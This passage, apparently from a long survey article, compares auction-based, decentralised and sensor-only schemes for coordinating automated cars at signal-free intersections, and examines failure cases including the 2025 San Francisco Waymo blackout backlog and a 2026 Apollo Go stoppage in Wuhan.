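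Molinari and Raisch prove that the cars will agree if every car can communicate with every other and messages arrive without delay. They also assume that the bidding takes much less than the 30 milliseconds between updates. If each round took 5 milliseconds, 20 cars would need 100 milliseconds, more than three times that interval. Reaching agreement is harder still over a radio link that loses messages. Molinari and Raisch's simulations cover at most 90 seconds of traffic at one intersection, with no left turns and no comparison with traffic lights. In separate simulations on a realistic city road network, the same algorithm let more traffic through than traditional solutions.

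These bids don't reflect urgency, and nobody pays. The method sets the crossing order without a coordinator, but it loses the main advantage of an auction. It also rewards cars for approaching fast.

*Decentralized approaches for autonomous vehicles coordination* (Gherardini, Cabri and Montangero, 2022) describes a system in which cars near the intersection broadcast their bids and cross in order, highest first. A newcomer moves ahead of lower bidders without a new auction. The paper compares this with two auctions run by roadside equipment. In the cooperative auction, all the bidders cross in order of their bids, while in the competitive one, only the winner crosses and the rest bid again. The table shows the average wait in seconds, including time spent queuing, for the best version of each on a simulated grid of 25 intersections.

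| Cars on the grid | Cooperative, with auctioneer | No auctioneer | Competitive, with auctioneer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25 | 78 | 127 |
| 100 | 30 | 78 | 164 |
| 120 | 32 | 83 | 203 |

Cars waited roughly three times as long without an auctioneer as in the cooperative auction, but they waited even longer in the competitive auction. The rule for treating losing bidders therefore mattered at least as much as having an auctioneer. Cars bid at random in these simulations, so the results do not show whether urgent cars got through sooner. Gherardini and colleagues recommend the version without an auctioneer for quiet places such as country intersections, and warn that it would need strong security to detect malicious cars.

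### False claims and bidding rings

Cars may bid dishonestly if the payment rule allows it. In Vasirani and Ossowski's auction, winners pay what they bid, so a car has a reason to bid less than the crossing is worth to it. The known payment rule that would prevent this takes too much computing for a combinatorial auction at an intersection. Low bids can make cars cross in the wrong order, although Vasirani and Ossowski argue that they only reduce the auctioneer's income. For example, a car that values crossing at 100¢ but bids 60¢ will lose to one that values it at 70¢ and bids honestly.

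Cars can gain by lying even when no money is involved. Vasirani and Ossowski assume that cars have no reason to misreport when they will arrive, but *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) shows that they can have a reason when the coordinator lets the car with the earlier requested time go first. Suppose a crossing takes 4 seconds, and cars A and B would like to cross at 10 and 11 seconds. If both are honest, A crosses at 10 and B at 14, which is 3 seconds late. If B says 9, it crosses at 9, only 2 seconds early, and A waits until 13. The paper proposes a rule that moves both cars equally from their preferred times, so that A crosses at 8.5 and B at 12.5. Neither can then gain by lying, but the model covers only two cars of the same kind.

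Bidders can also collude by forming a bidding ring. If three cars would honestly bid 50¢, 40¢ and 10¢, the winner pays 40¢. If the top two agree that the second will not bid, the winner pays only 10¢, and they can share the 30¢ they save. Two taxis from one company would not need to share the savings. Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues show in *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* that rings can also hold together in one-off auctions where winners pay their own bids. Cars outside the ring also benefit, at the auctioneer's expense, so they would have little reason to report the ring.

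A minimum price limits the damage. At 35¢, the ring in the example would save only 5¢. Members may also cheat their own ring. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) shows that an efficient ring that shares its savings gives members a reason to pose as several bidders. At a single intersection, a well-run ring still sends its most urgent member first, so it costs the city money without changing the order. The harm is greater over a whole trip, because ring members keep more of their budgets to outbid other cars later.

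### Cars that cannot afford to win

Designers have tried several ways to keep low bidders from waiting forever. Carlino and colleagues' system bid adds one cent to a stopped car's bid, then multiplies the total by the number of seconds the car has waited. With no other adjustments, a car with no money that had waited 51 seconds would beat a stream of cars bidding 50¢. This does not guarantee the car a turn, because a high enough bid can still beat it. In *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), cars similarly raise their own bids as they wait.

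Vasirani and Ossowski say their system cannot reject a car forever, because once a car has stopped at the edge of the intersection, the cars behind it can no longer request a reservation. As published, however, this rule applies to each lane separately, so it does not seem to stop cars on the crossing road from repeatedly outbidding the stopped car.

Gherardini and colleagues boosted bids from long queues to prevent starvation, but average waits rose in every configuration they tested.

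Even if every car gets through, people with more money wait less. Vasirani and Ossowski reply that wealthier drivers would be paying more towards the roads. Carlino and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same number of credits each week or month, and assigning them to people rather than cars so that owning several cars brings no advantage. But *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) points out that the wealthy can still buy priority if people can sell the credits.

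An alternative is "karma", a score that a car earns by giving way and spends by going first. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) models this for pairs of cars meeting at intersections. Each car has between 0 and 12 points and can bid any number of them. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid to the other car, up to that car's 12-point limit, so a car that keeps losing gains enough points to win later.

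Censi and colleagues calculated how self-interested cars would bid and then simulated 200 of them, each urgent half the time. Cars that gave future delays substantial weight did almost as well as a central planner that knew which cars were urgent. Cars that ignored the future spent all their points whenever they were urgent and did much worse, though still better than tossing a coin. The model assumes that cars meet at random and are urgent equally often. The intersection needs no auctioneer, but the cars need a shared, trustworthy record of everyone's points, which Censi and colleagues suggest keeping on a blockchain.

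Later work has moved towards using karma with real people. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants bid points against an opponent while their urgency changed randomly between rounds. *CARMA* (2022) describes a scheme for congested roads that shares out the points it collects among all commuters each day, but notes that bidding is hard to implement and less intuitive than other policies. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) raises a different objection to serving the most urgent people first. If urgency means being late for work, people who always leave on time lose out, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Karma counters this by making each claim use up points.

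Kosay, Saltan and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*, avoid bids. They doubt that artificial currencies have much value outside the system, and note that tolls fall hardest on poorer drivers. Their system treats a car's request as slightly earlier or later depending on its route, which encourages drivers to avoid congested roads. In simulations on the Sioux Falls road network, this closed up to 71% of the gap between the traffic pattern that selfish route choices produce and the best possible one. The method cannot favour urgent passengers because it doesn't collect information about urgency.

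### Cars that ignore the result

An auction decides which cars may go but cannot make them comply. A slot is wasted if its winner does not use it, and a loser that goes anyway may cause a crash. Sayin and colleagues assume a regulation that cars must cross exactly at their allotted times. Vasirani and Ossowski let a car replace its bid only with one at least as high, so that it cannot scare off rivals with a large bid and then buy the same slot cheaply. Censi and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments, which stop a car from later denying its bid. None of these measures physically stops a car from entering the intersection out of turn.

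Molinari and Raisch's design is especially vulnerable to a car that loses the auction but enters the intersection anyway, because each car plans around only the cars ahead of it in its lane or above it on the list. A winner that stalls short of the conflict point causes less trouble, since its bid falls with its speed and moving cars will soon outbid it. Protection against a loser that enters anyway has to come from outside the auction, for example from a car's own emergency braking, roadside sensors or the wide gaps that Khayatian and colleagues leave for a rogue vehicle.

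### Negotiating over more than the order

In recent research, cars also negotiate over more than who goes first. In *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (2026), cars or robots on a collision course bid for the right to change their movement less, and the losers make more of the evasive manoeuvre. Under the pricing rule, no other strategy beats honest bidding, so the group can share the work efficiently without revealing its preferences to a planner beforehand.

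Language models could let cars communicate their goals in words. *LIDSA* (2026) uses a language model as the arbitrator at a signal-free intersection. The model assigns the right of way before any car enters, based on the intentions of all the approaching cars and the traffic around the conflict zone. This is still centralised coordination, with the same single point of failure as an auctioneer. Other systems let the cars talk to one another. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes two of them. In CoLMDriver, cars exchange proposed actions and revise them with the help of a critic before turning them into paths. AgentsCoMerge uses dialogue to coordinate merging from a ramp.

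According to the survey, these methods make cars' intentions easier to inspect, but deployment would still require a shared picture of the traffic, aligned timing, a reliable link between words and vehicle control, and safety checks. Conversation also brings back the problem that auctions were meant to solve, because a car can claim to be late for a flight without paying anything. Unless the cars also pay with money or credits, a persuasive car could win priority over an urgent one.

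## The case for having no coordinator

A coordinator or auctioneer needs equipment at every intersection it serves, and a city has to pay for it. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) point out in *Replacing the Stop Sign* that small intersections without signals far outnumber the busy ones that would justify the expense. A single remote server could schedule cars at all of them, but Regnath, Birkner and Steinhorst object in *CISCAV* that this would require a constant mobile connection and would be very sensitive to network delays. Cars that decide the crossing order among themselves need neither roadside equipment nor a remote server.

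Removing the coordinator removes the single point of failure, and an attacker who takes over a car in principle gains control of only that car, not the whole intersection. *Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections* (Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani, 2025), a University of Sydney study, adds that if cars rely on their own sensors, manufacturers can adopt a common crossing rule without agreeing on radio equipment.

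The strength of this case in practice depends on how the cars coordinate. They can broadcast claims on the intersection, plan around one another's published plans, or rely only on watching the road.

### Broadcasting claims

In the protocol of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, cars send two types of message and do not reply to either. A Claim identifies the sender and gives its lane and turn, when it will enter and leave the intersection, and whether it has stopped at the entrance. A Cancel withdraws the Claim. Each car keeps repeating its latest message.

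An approaching car listens for other cars' Claims before sending its own. Its radio reaches about 200 metres, but it must not send anything until it is 75 metres from the intersection, so it has time to collect them. At 50 km/h, it covers those last 75 metres in 5.4 seconds. It works out the earliest time it could cross, and if another car's Claim takes priority over its own, it looks for the next slot it can get. It must broadcast its Claim for at least 0.4 seconds before entering the intersection, and must leave by the time stated in the Claim.

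Two Claims conflict if the cars' paths are incompatible and their times overlap. The cars settle a conflict by taking these rules in order:

1. If both cars are moving, the one that will leave the intersection first has priority.
2. If both have stopped, the car on the right has priority.
3. If neither is on the right, a car going straight has priority over a turning one.
4. If that does not settle it, the car with the lower identification number has priority.

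Suppose a northbound car claims the intersection from 10.0 to 11.0 seconds and an eastbound car claims it from 10.4 to 11.6. Both are moving, and the northbound car will leave first, so the eastbound car slows a little and claims a slot starting at 11.0, and neither car has to stop.

A stopped car has priority over every moving one, even if their paths do not cross. If two cars are moving and a third is waiting at the entrance, the first two must cancel their Claims until the third sets off.

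Every car applies the same rules to the same Claims, so all should arrive at the same order without a vote. This works only if each car has heard all relevant Claims and has the same list of compatible paths. In simulation, cars began to collide once 40% or more of the messages were lost. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues make safety a design goal and test it in simulation, but they prove neither safety nor liveness. If cars stop at all four entrances at once, each has another on its right, so the second rule alone does not decide which goes first. Presumably one of the cars then moves its Claim to a later slot before the others do.

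The simulated intersection had one lane in each direction. When fewer than 720 cars an hour arrived in total (0.2 per second), cars crossed with almost no delay. A four-way stop delayed each car by about 3 seconds even on an empty road, and traffic lights delayed each car by about 18. The lights were easy to beat because each of the four roads had its own green phase in a 52-second cycle, so a car arriving at a random moment would wait 17 seconds on average even with no other traffic.

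The scheme worked up to about 0.4 cars per second, or 1,440 an hour, and then queues began to build. At that point some car is nearly always waiting at the entrance, so moving cars cannot keep their Claims and almost every car has to stop before crossing. The intersection then works like a four-way stop that lets compatible cars cross together. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues recommend a coordinator for heavier traffic.

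The rule about stopped cars also weakens the claim that an attacker gains only one car, because a car that falsely reports that it has stopped forces every moving car to cancel. An ordinary selfish car could also benefit from the same false report, and VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest deterring this with spot checks at random intersections, much as police check drivers now.

Regnath and colleagues had their cars agree on a crossing order instead of crossing times, so that a car held up by a pedestrian does not disrupt a schedule. The first car on each road joins a group, and each member looks up the order for the group's combination of turns in a table stored in every car. Suppose the car from the west is going straight, the car from the east is turning left, and the cars from the north and south are turning right. In the table, the cars from the east, north and south cross together,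 and the car from the west follows. The members keep broadcasting the order until each has received the same one from all the others, and only then do they cross. After crossing, they tell the next group that they have crossed.

In a simulation by Regnath and colleagues, with one car arriving every two seconds on each of four roads, the average delay was 32 seconds, compared with 150 for conventional controls such as traffic lights or priority roads. Cars cross in groups with at most one car from each road, so cars in a queue keep stopping and starting. A group also waits forever if it misses the message that the group before it has finished, although Regnath and colleagues say cars could use their sensors to solve this.

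Regnath and colleagues also ran Dresner and Stone's published simulator on a similar intersection with the same traffic. The central coordinator caused an average delay of 13.5 seconds, less than half the delay of their own scheme but far more than the 0.2 seconds they quote from the original paper. They attribute the gap between the two coordinator figures to differences in settings such as the number of lanes and the speed limit. Delay figures from different papers are therefore not a reliable way to tell which design is faster.

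### Planning around one another

Claims settle which car goes first but do little to make the whole group's crossing efficient. A second family of schemes treats the crossing as an optimisation problem and has each car solve part of it.

Chalaki and Malikopoulos (2020), in *Optimal Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Multiple Adjacent Intersections*, let each car plan once, when it comes within range. The car works out when it would arrive at its present speed. It then checks the times other cars have already planned for the same part of the intersection and takes the first gap long enough for its own crossing.

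For example, a car enters the controlled stretch 150 metres before the intersection at 12 metres per second. At that speed, it would arrive after 12.5 seconds and take 1.25 seconds to cross the 15-metre intersection. If another car will occupy the intersection from 12.0 to 13.25 seconds, the new car can slow to an average of 11.3 metres per second and arrive at 13.25. If a third car plans to cross from 14.0 to 15.25 seconds, the gap between the other two is too short, so the new car slows to an average of 9.8 metres per second and arrives at 15.25.

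Once it has an arrival time, the car calculates how to meet it with as little acceleration and braking as possible. It minimises

½ ∫ (acceleration)² dt,

which makes one hard stop cost much more than a long, gentle slowdown, and so saves fuel. To allow for cars that stray from their plans, Chalaki and Malikopoulos keep the intersection empty between two cars for twice the largest position error divided by the lowest permitted speed. With an error of 1 metre and a lowest speed of 5 metres per second, that is 0.4 seconds.

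If the errors stay within that limit and the messages arrive, no two plans conflict, because each car fits its plan around all the earlier ones. Chalaki and Malikopoulos leave communication errors and delays to later work, and their cars do not turn.

In simulations of three neighbouring intersections with 600 to 1,400 cars an hour in each lane, average delay was 47% to 85% lower than with fixed-time traffic lights. The reduction in travel time shrank from 24% in the lightest traffic to 11% in the heaviest. In a second test, on a map of three intersections in Wilmington, Delaware, average delay was 2.6 seconds in the lightest traffic and 8.7 in the heaviest, compared with 15.9 and 20.0 with lights. The simulated cars at the lights behaved like human drivers, so part of the gain may come from automated driving. The simulations did not reach the traffic level at which the method would fail.

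Chalaki and Malikopoulos call this design decentralised, and each car does make its own plan. But a new car learns the others' plans from a shared computer called a coordinator, which stores every plan, numbers the cars as they arrive and breaks ties at random. Chalaki and Malikopoulos stress that it only acts as a database and makes no decisions. Even so, the design is close to a central one in how it can fail. If the coordinator fails, new cars have nothing to plan around, and if it gives out a wrong plan, every later car will act on it.

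In *A Decentralised Approach to Intersection Traffic Management*, Vu, Aknine and Ramchurn let cars keep revising their plans together. They use distributed constraint optimisation, in which each participant sets one variable and all try to minimise a shared total cost. Here each car sets the time it enters the intersection, and its cost is how long it waits. Any combination of times that would make two cars collide, or make one overtake another in its lane, has infinite cost.

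In one of their examples, cars 1 and 2 head north in the same lane, and car 3 heads west across their path. The table gives the time step at which each car enters under different plans.

| Plan | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each car goes as early as it can (unsafe) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Each newcomer takes the first safe time | 5 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Cars 2 and 3 optimise, car 1 keeps its time | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
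| All three optimise | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The best plan makes car 1 wait two steps, although it arrived first, so that car 3 can go without waiting. The cars find such plans by sending each other messages that rate each possible crossing time, then updating the ratings and sending them again. Vu and colleagues note that this method, called max-sum, may never settle on a plan, although it usually finds good ones.

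When cars could keep revising their times, they waited about 60% less in rush hour than under first come, first served. Waits did not improve significantly when each car chose once and kept its time, so the benefit comes from the revisions, which take a lot of communication. Vu and colleagues cut the work by letting one agent decide for each lane, which might be a car in the lane or part of the traffic control system. Even then, the cars exchanged 7,880 times as many messages in rush hour as under first come, first served.

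The fully decentralised version, in which each car is a separate decision-maker, failed in fairly light traffic. With two new cars per lane every ten time steps, it could not find a plan within the six-second limit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. The lane version still worked with five new cars, which Vu and colleagues treat as rush hour.

Because the cars may run out of time, Vu and colleagues add an "intersection agent". It immediately gives every arriving car a safe entry time and keeps the current list of times, which all the cars can read. The cars then try to improve on those times. Safety therefore depends on a shared component, although Vu and colleagues present the design as a way to avoid a single point of failure.

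*Resilient Intersection Management With Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance* describes a similar arrangement more explicitly. Each car downloads a map of reserved tiles from the intersection manager, plans its own path and finds a time when the path is free. Two cars may download the same map and pick the same free tiles, so the manager must still check each plan and give final permission. The cars do much of the computing, but none can cross if the manager stops working.

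This division of labour helps when something blocks the road, since each car can plan a path around the obstacle. In simulations based on a Manhattan intersection, an obstacle in the middle cut the flow to 94% of its normal level, compared with 90% under a coordinator that closed the blocked lanes. The coordinator had shorter delays, however, at 0.6 seconds per car against 4.7. Without an obstacle, the two designs performed almost identically, so in ordinary traffic the only gain from moving the computing into the cars was a lighter load on the manager.

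### Using sensors alone

Cars that exchange no messages have no network that could fail and no radio channel on which an attacker could send them false information. *Passive, decentralized, and fully autonomous intersection access control* (Khoury and Khoury, 2014) described an early version of this approach, in which cars make decisions from sensing and beacon information. It outperformed both all-way stops and traffic lights that respond to traffic. The design trades some crossing efficiency for lower cost and better security and privacy.

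Soltani and colleagues have worked out a fuller scheme, in which every car follows the same steps many times as it approaches.

It first measures the position and speed of all the cars near the intersection. It infers where each one is going from its lane, since the design assumes that each lane leads in only one direction. It then calculates each car's priority, which is

speed ÷ distance to the intersection,

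or one divided by the time the car will take to arrive. A car 30 metres away at 15 metres per second has a priority of 0.5, and beats a car 20 metres away at 5 metres per second, which has 0.25. This is almost the same formula as Molinari and Raisch's bid, and it too favours cars that approach fast.

In each conflict zone, the car with the highest priority goes first. Any other car that needs the zone predicts when the first car will leave and can enter no sooner than one second after that. If the first car will leave in 3 seconds, a car due to arrive in 4.5 seconds can carry on, but one due in 3.5 has to brake. A car accelerates only if it can enter every zone on its path at a safe time. When two cars have the same priority, each randomly chooses whether to treat itself as first. Half the time they make the same choice and try again, so the chance that they are still tied after ten attempts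 is below 0.1%.

Small differences in timing matter less as the intersection fills up. Once there are a quarter as many cars nearby as would fit in a traffic jam, the cars further back stop early and let queues on other roads clear in groups. The cars thus start to cross in phases, much as they would at a traffic light.

Soltani and colleagues simulated an intersection of four roads and left out right turns, which conflict with nothing in their layout. When traffic peaked at 3,600 cars an hour, the average delay was 0.9 seconds with their scheme and 23.7 seconds when cars went strictly in order of arrival. The second figure is far above the delays Dresner and Stone found for their reservations, so the comparison does not show that sensors beat a coordinator. In every test, the scheme had shorter average delays than lights that respond to queues, and its maximum flow was slightly higher, at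 6,840 cars an hour against 6,680.

The researchers also added typical sensor errors, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in position and half a metre per second in speed. No cars collided, but delays grew:

| Peak traffic (cars per hour) | Average delay with exact sensors | Average delay with sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 0.9 s | 1.3 s |
| 4,800 | 4.1 s | 8.1 s |
| 7,200 | 180.7 s | 193.6 s |

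The scheme stops working well somewhere between the traffic levels in the last two rows. At the highest level, more cars arrive than the intersection can carry, and cars wait three minutes on average.

The cars also have to detect each other. By the formulas of Soltani and colleagues, a car with a top speed of 15 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared and needing 10 metres to clear a conflict zone, must start detecting traffic about 56 metres away along each road. Car sensors reach much further than that, but not through a building on the corner, so two cars approaching a city junction at right angles may not detect each other until they are much closer. The simulations did not include blocked views. Radio or a roadside camera would solve the problem, but would require the equipment that the scheme was supposed to avoid.

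### Whether such schemes can guarantee anything

Mariani and colleagues doubt emergent schemes because of the crashes at crowded junctions, and also because such schemes often involve chance and only partial, local information, which may make it prohibitively difficult to prove safety and liveness in general.

Soltani and colleagues offer a partial answer by proving that the cars cannot deadlock. A deadlock requires a circle of cars, each waiting for the next. One car in the circle must have the highest priority, so it may go, and the circle breaks. They also argue that no two cars can be in the same zone at once if sensors are perfect, predictions are accurate and each car carries out its decisions within a known error.

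Both arguments depend on every car ranking the others the same way. With imperfect sensors, two cars with similar priorities may each decide that the other should go first, or that it should go first itself. Soltani and colleagues reply that cars correct such mistakes at the next step and that errors shrink as cars get closer. Their simulations support this, but the proof does not cover it.

Ruling out deadlock also does not guarantee liveness. A car that has stopped has a priority close to zero, so a steady stream of moving cars could keep outranking it. Soltani and colleagues add a rule that favours a car once it has waited too long, but they do not prove a limit on how long a car can wait.

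Their scheme also meets the objection by giving up some of the freedom that Mariani and colleagues had in mind. Every manufacturer must install the same rule, and every car must obey it like a traffic law instead of acting in its own interest. This shared rule makes a proof possible. Soltani and colleagues say cars could detect a rule-breaker and give way to it, but they leave enforcement to future research.

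Other researchers leave the cars more freedom. In *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the cars play a game in which each chooses whether to speed up or slow down. When one road counts as the major road, its cars keep close to their preferred speeds, and most cars on the minor road wait. Without that distinction, an order still emerges in which the leading cars go first and the others yield. *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (2026) also aims for a safe crossing with no order fixed in advance, but assumes that each car declares where it is going and follows its path perfectly.

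A more cautious approach keeps today's traffic rules. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (2026) describes a planner for a single automated car, which follows local rules such as yielding to the right and watches what other road users do. The other cars only need to drive as they normally would, but this approach loses most of the time that coordination could save.

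The evidence for sensor-only crossing is still limited. *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) reports experiments in which cars with no radio or coordinator braked smoothly and avoided one another, though under simplified assumptions. Soltani and colleagues planned to test their own method next on small mobile robots.

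## What happens when a car, the coordinator or the network link fails

A reservation system can guarantee that no two cars are scheduled to be on the same tile of road at the same time, but it can't guarantee that each car will leave on time. If a tyre bursts or a motor cuts out halfway across, the car stays on tiles that the coordinator has recorded as free, and the coordinator keeps sending other cars over them.

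### One car stops dead

Dresner and Stone simulated this kind of breakdown in 2008. Under their system, cars normally ignore whatever they detect inside the intersection.

In each run, Dresner and Stone picked a random point in the intersection and drew two lines through it, one along each road. The first car to cross either line stopped immediately and stayed there. Any car that touched a stopped car also stopped for good. The simulation then ran for another 60 seconds. Dresner and Stone give results for intersections with three and six lanes in each direction, which carried about 5 and 10 cars a second in total, close to the system's maximum.

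They then added two safeguards. As soon as the coordinator learns of a crash, it rejects all new requests and broadcasts an alarm. It needs the alarm because it cannot reliably cancel reservations. Messages can get lost, and Dresner and Stone point out that a self-interested car would not acknowledge a cancellation. A car that receives the alarm starts using its sensors again and stays out of the intersection if it can stop in time. Cars already inside keep going and brake only to avoid a collision, because stopping them all would leave more obstacles in the way.

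The table shows the average number of crashed cars, including the one that the researchers stopped.

| Safeguards | 3 lanes each way | 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Coordinator rejects requests, no car hears the alarm | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Coordinator rejects requests, 60% of cars hear the alarm | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| Coordinator rejects requests, every car hears the alarm | 1.36 | 1.77 |

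Without safeguards, cars kept driving into the wreckage until it filled the intersection and extended beyond it. At the larger intersection, cars were still crashing when the minute ended. Rejecting new requests prevented most of these crashes even when no car received the alarm. When every car received it, more than 60% of incidents involved only the car that the researchers had stopped.

The alarm also made the remaining crashes less violent. Dresner and Stone estimated damage by adding the squares of the cars' speeds on impact, since the energy of a crash grows with the square of speed. At the six-lane intersection, rejecting requests cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and the alarm halved what remained. Without the alarm, damage built up as fast as before for about three seconds, because cars that already had reservations kept arriving.

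Pile-ups were smaller when human drivers made up 5% of the traffic, involving 19.3 and 49.3 cars without safeguards. But those runs had only a third as much traffic, so the difference does not show that a few human drivers make the system safer.

### Would crashes fall by 80%?

Dresner and Stone infer that a system like theirs would reduce collisions at intersections by over 80%. They start from a 2002 US government report that blamed over 95% of crashes on driver error. If automated cars prevent all of those, about 5% of today's crashes remain. In the worst case with the safeguards working, each one involves 3.23 cars. Even if every crash today involved only one car, the number of crashed cars would fall to

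0.05 × 3.23 ≈ 0.16

of today's number, a drop of 84%.

Assuming one car per crash makes the estimate cautious. If the average crash today involves two cars, the drop is 92%. The simulated traffic was also heavy, and a breakdown on a quieter road would put fewer cars at risk.

Other assumptions favour the system. Automated cars may prevent driver error but have software faults that cause new kinds of crash. If these faults caused crashes equal to more than about 1.2% of today's total, crashes would fall by less than 80%. At about 26%, the benefit would disappear. But the 95% figure covers all driving, and Dresner and Stone expect driver error to cause an even larger share of crashes at intersections.

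The estimate depends most on the assumption that the coordinator learns of the crash immediately. Without safeguards, the same calculation gives about 4.5 times as many crashed cars as today at a six-lane intersection, and 1.4 times as many at a three-lane one. Dresner and Stone suggest that a device like an airbag trigger could report a collision, but a car that stalls without hitting anything would not set it off. Cameras could find the stalled car, though more slowly. The coordinator could also notice a missing Done message, but that message is optional, and the coordinator would notice its absence late. For each second of delay at the six-lane intersection, the coordinator might admit another ten cars.

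Dresner and Stone tested only cars that stop dead. They left jammed steering, failed brakes and stuck accelerators for later work. A car that cannot stop could hit others well away from its reserved path, so the figures in the table may not apply to it.

### Silent and wrong coordinators

If a coordinator stops responding, cars that already have reservations cross as planned. The others get no reply and have to stop at the line. No cars collide, but traffic stops once the cars with reservations have crossed. With 5 cars arriving every second, a ten-minute outage would leave 3,000 cars waiting. If they were spread evenly over twelve approach lanes and each took up 7 metres, every queue would be 1.75 kilometres long and would probably block neighbouring intersections.

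A silent coordinator also grants no new reservations, so one of the two safeguards is already in place. If a car breaks down during the outage, the pile-up should be no worse on average than in the runs where no car received the alarm.

A coordinator that keeps working but gives wrong answers is much more dangerous. Suppose it restarts and loses its record of reservations. In the earlier example of two crossing cars, the northbound car had reserved the south-east tile until 10.4 seconds, so the coordinator rejected an eastbound car due there at 10.3. After a restart, it would find no conflict and confirm the eastbound car too. Neither car would brake for the other, since both ignore what they detect inside the intersection. They would collide even though each had kept to its reservation, and the alarm could only protect the cars behind them.

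Mariani and colleagues conclude that centralised schemes offer the best guarantees of safety and liveness because they control cars so strictly, but those guarantees hold only while the coordinator's instructions are correct. Cars are better protected if they check those instructions, as in the Ulm-Lehr trial, where each car made sure it could comply safely. If cars also used their sensors inside the intersection, they could brake for a car that was not supposed to be there. But they would need larger gaps to avoid braking for ordinary traffic, and would lose some of the time that reservations save.

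Engineers can make some faults less dangerous by having the coordinator stop responding instead of giving wrong answers. A restarted coordinator could grant nothing until every reservation it might have issued has expired, which would take 30 seconds if cars can book up to 30 seconds ahead. A separate program could also check the record for two cars on one tile at the same time and shut the coordinator down if it found any. Both measures cause queues to prevent collisions.

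A coordinator can also work correctly but too slowly, and a long enough delay has much the same effect as no answer. Cars queue while they wait, and the queue may hold up cars that don't need an answer.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Two robotaxi stoppages show what can happen when many cars depend on the same service. The cars were driving on ordinary public streets, not testing a signal-free intersection, and were not coordinating crossings with one another.

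On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so in principle each car can cross without outside help. But in some cases a car sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo says in its blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

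Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and at first the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and some cars waited at intersections where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

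A backlog can grow quickly even if remote staff are only slightly overloaded. Suppose they can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait six minutes. Waiting cars can also block other robotaxis, which may then need help themselves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis did block others, and suggested that a company may need to free particular cars first instead of treating each one separately.

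Most of the published figures can be reconciled, although they look inconsistent. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area for at least some of the time. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help, or about two stops per car. A county agency, SFCTA (2026), reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently counting stops as cars. It also reported 63 manual retrievals, just under 4% of the 1,593 stops, which fits Waymo's statement that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

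Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour. Waymo has not said how long the stops lasted.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's account, lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a city transit vehicle by 41.

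Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city found at least four such incidents. SFMTA thinks its own count is too low because staff had more urgent work than keeping records. The agency also says it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

Waymo's later accounts support the explanation that the company managed its queue of requests badly, since staff were evidently receiving requests and most of the cars eventually drove on. Smith had suggested this as one possibility, along with the cars losing their mobile connection to remote staff or rejecting the advice they received. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), experts said the blackout had probably cut that connection. Lost connections may still have affected some cars.

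Waymo did not have enough staff to deal with the surge, and it declined to tell city supervisors how many cars each remote employee looks after. In ordinary traffic, cars need help at different times, so a small team can support a large fleet. During the blackout, many cars sent the same request at once. The blackout also affected the company's buildings, so a fault in one substation disrupted the signals, the depots and, indirectly, the remote staff.

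### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The next morning, police blamed a suspected system failure and said nobody was injured.

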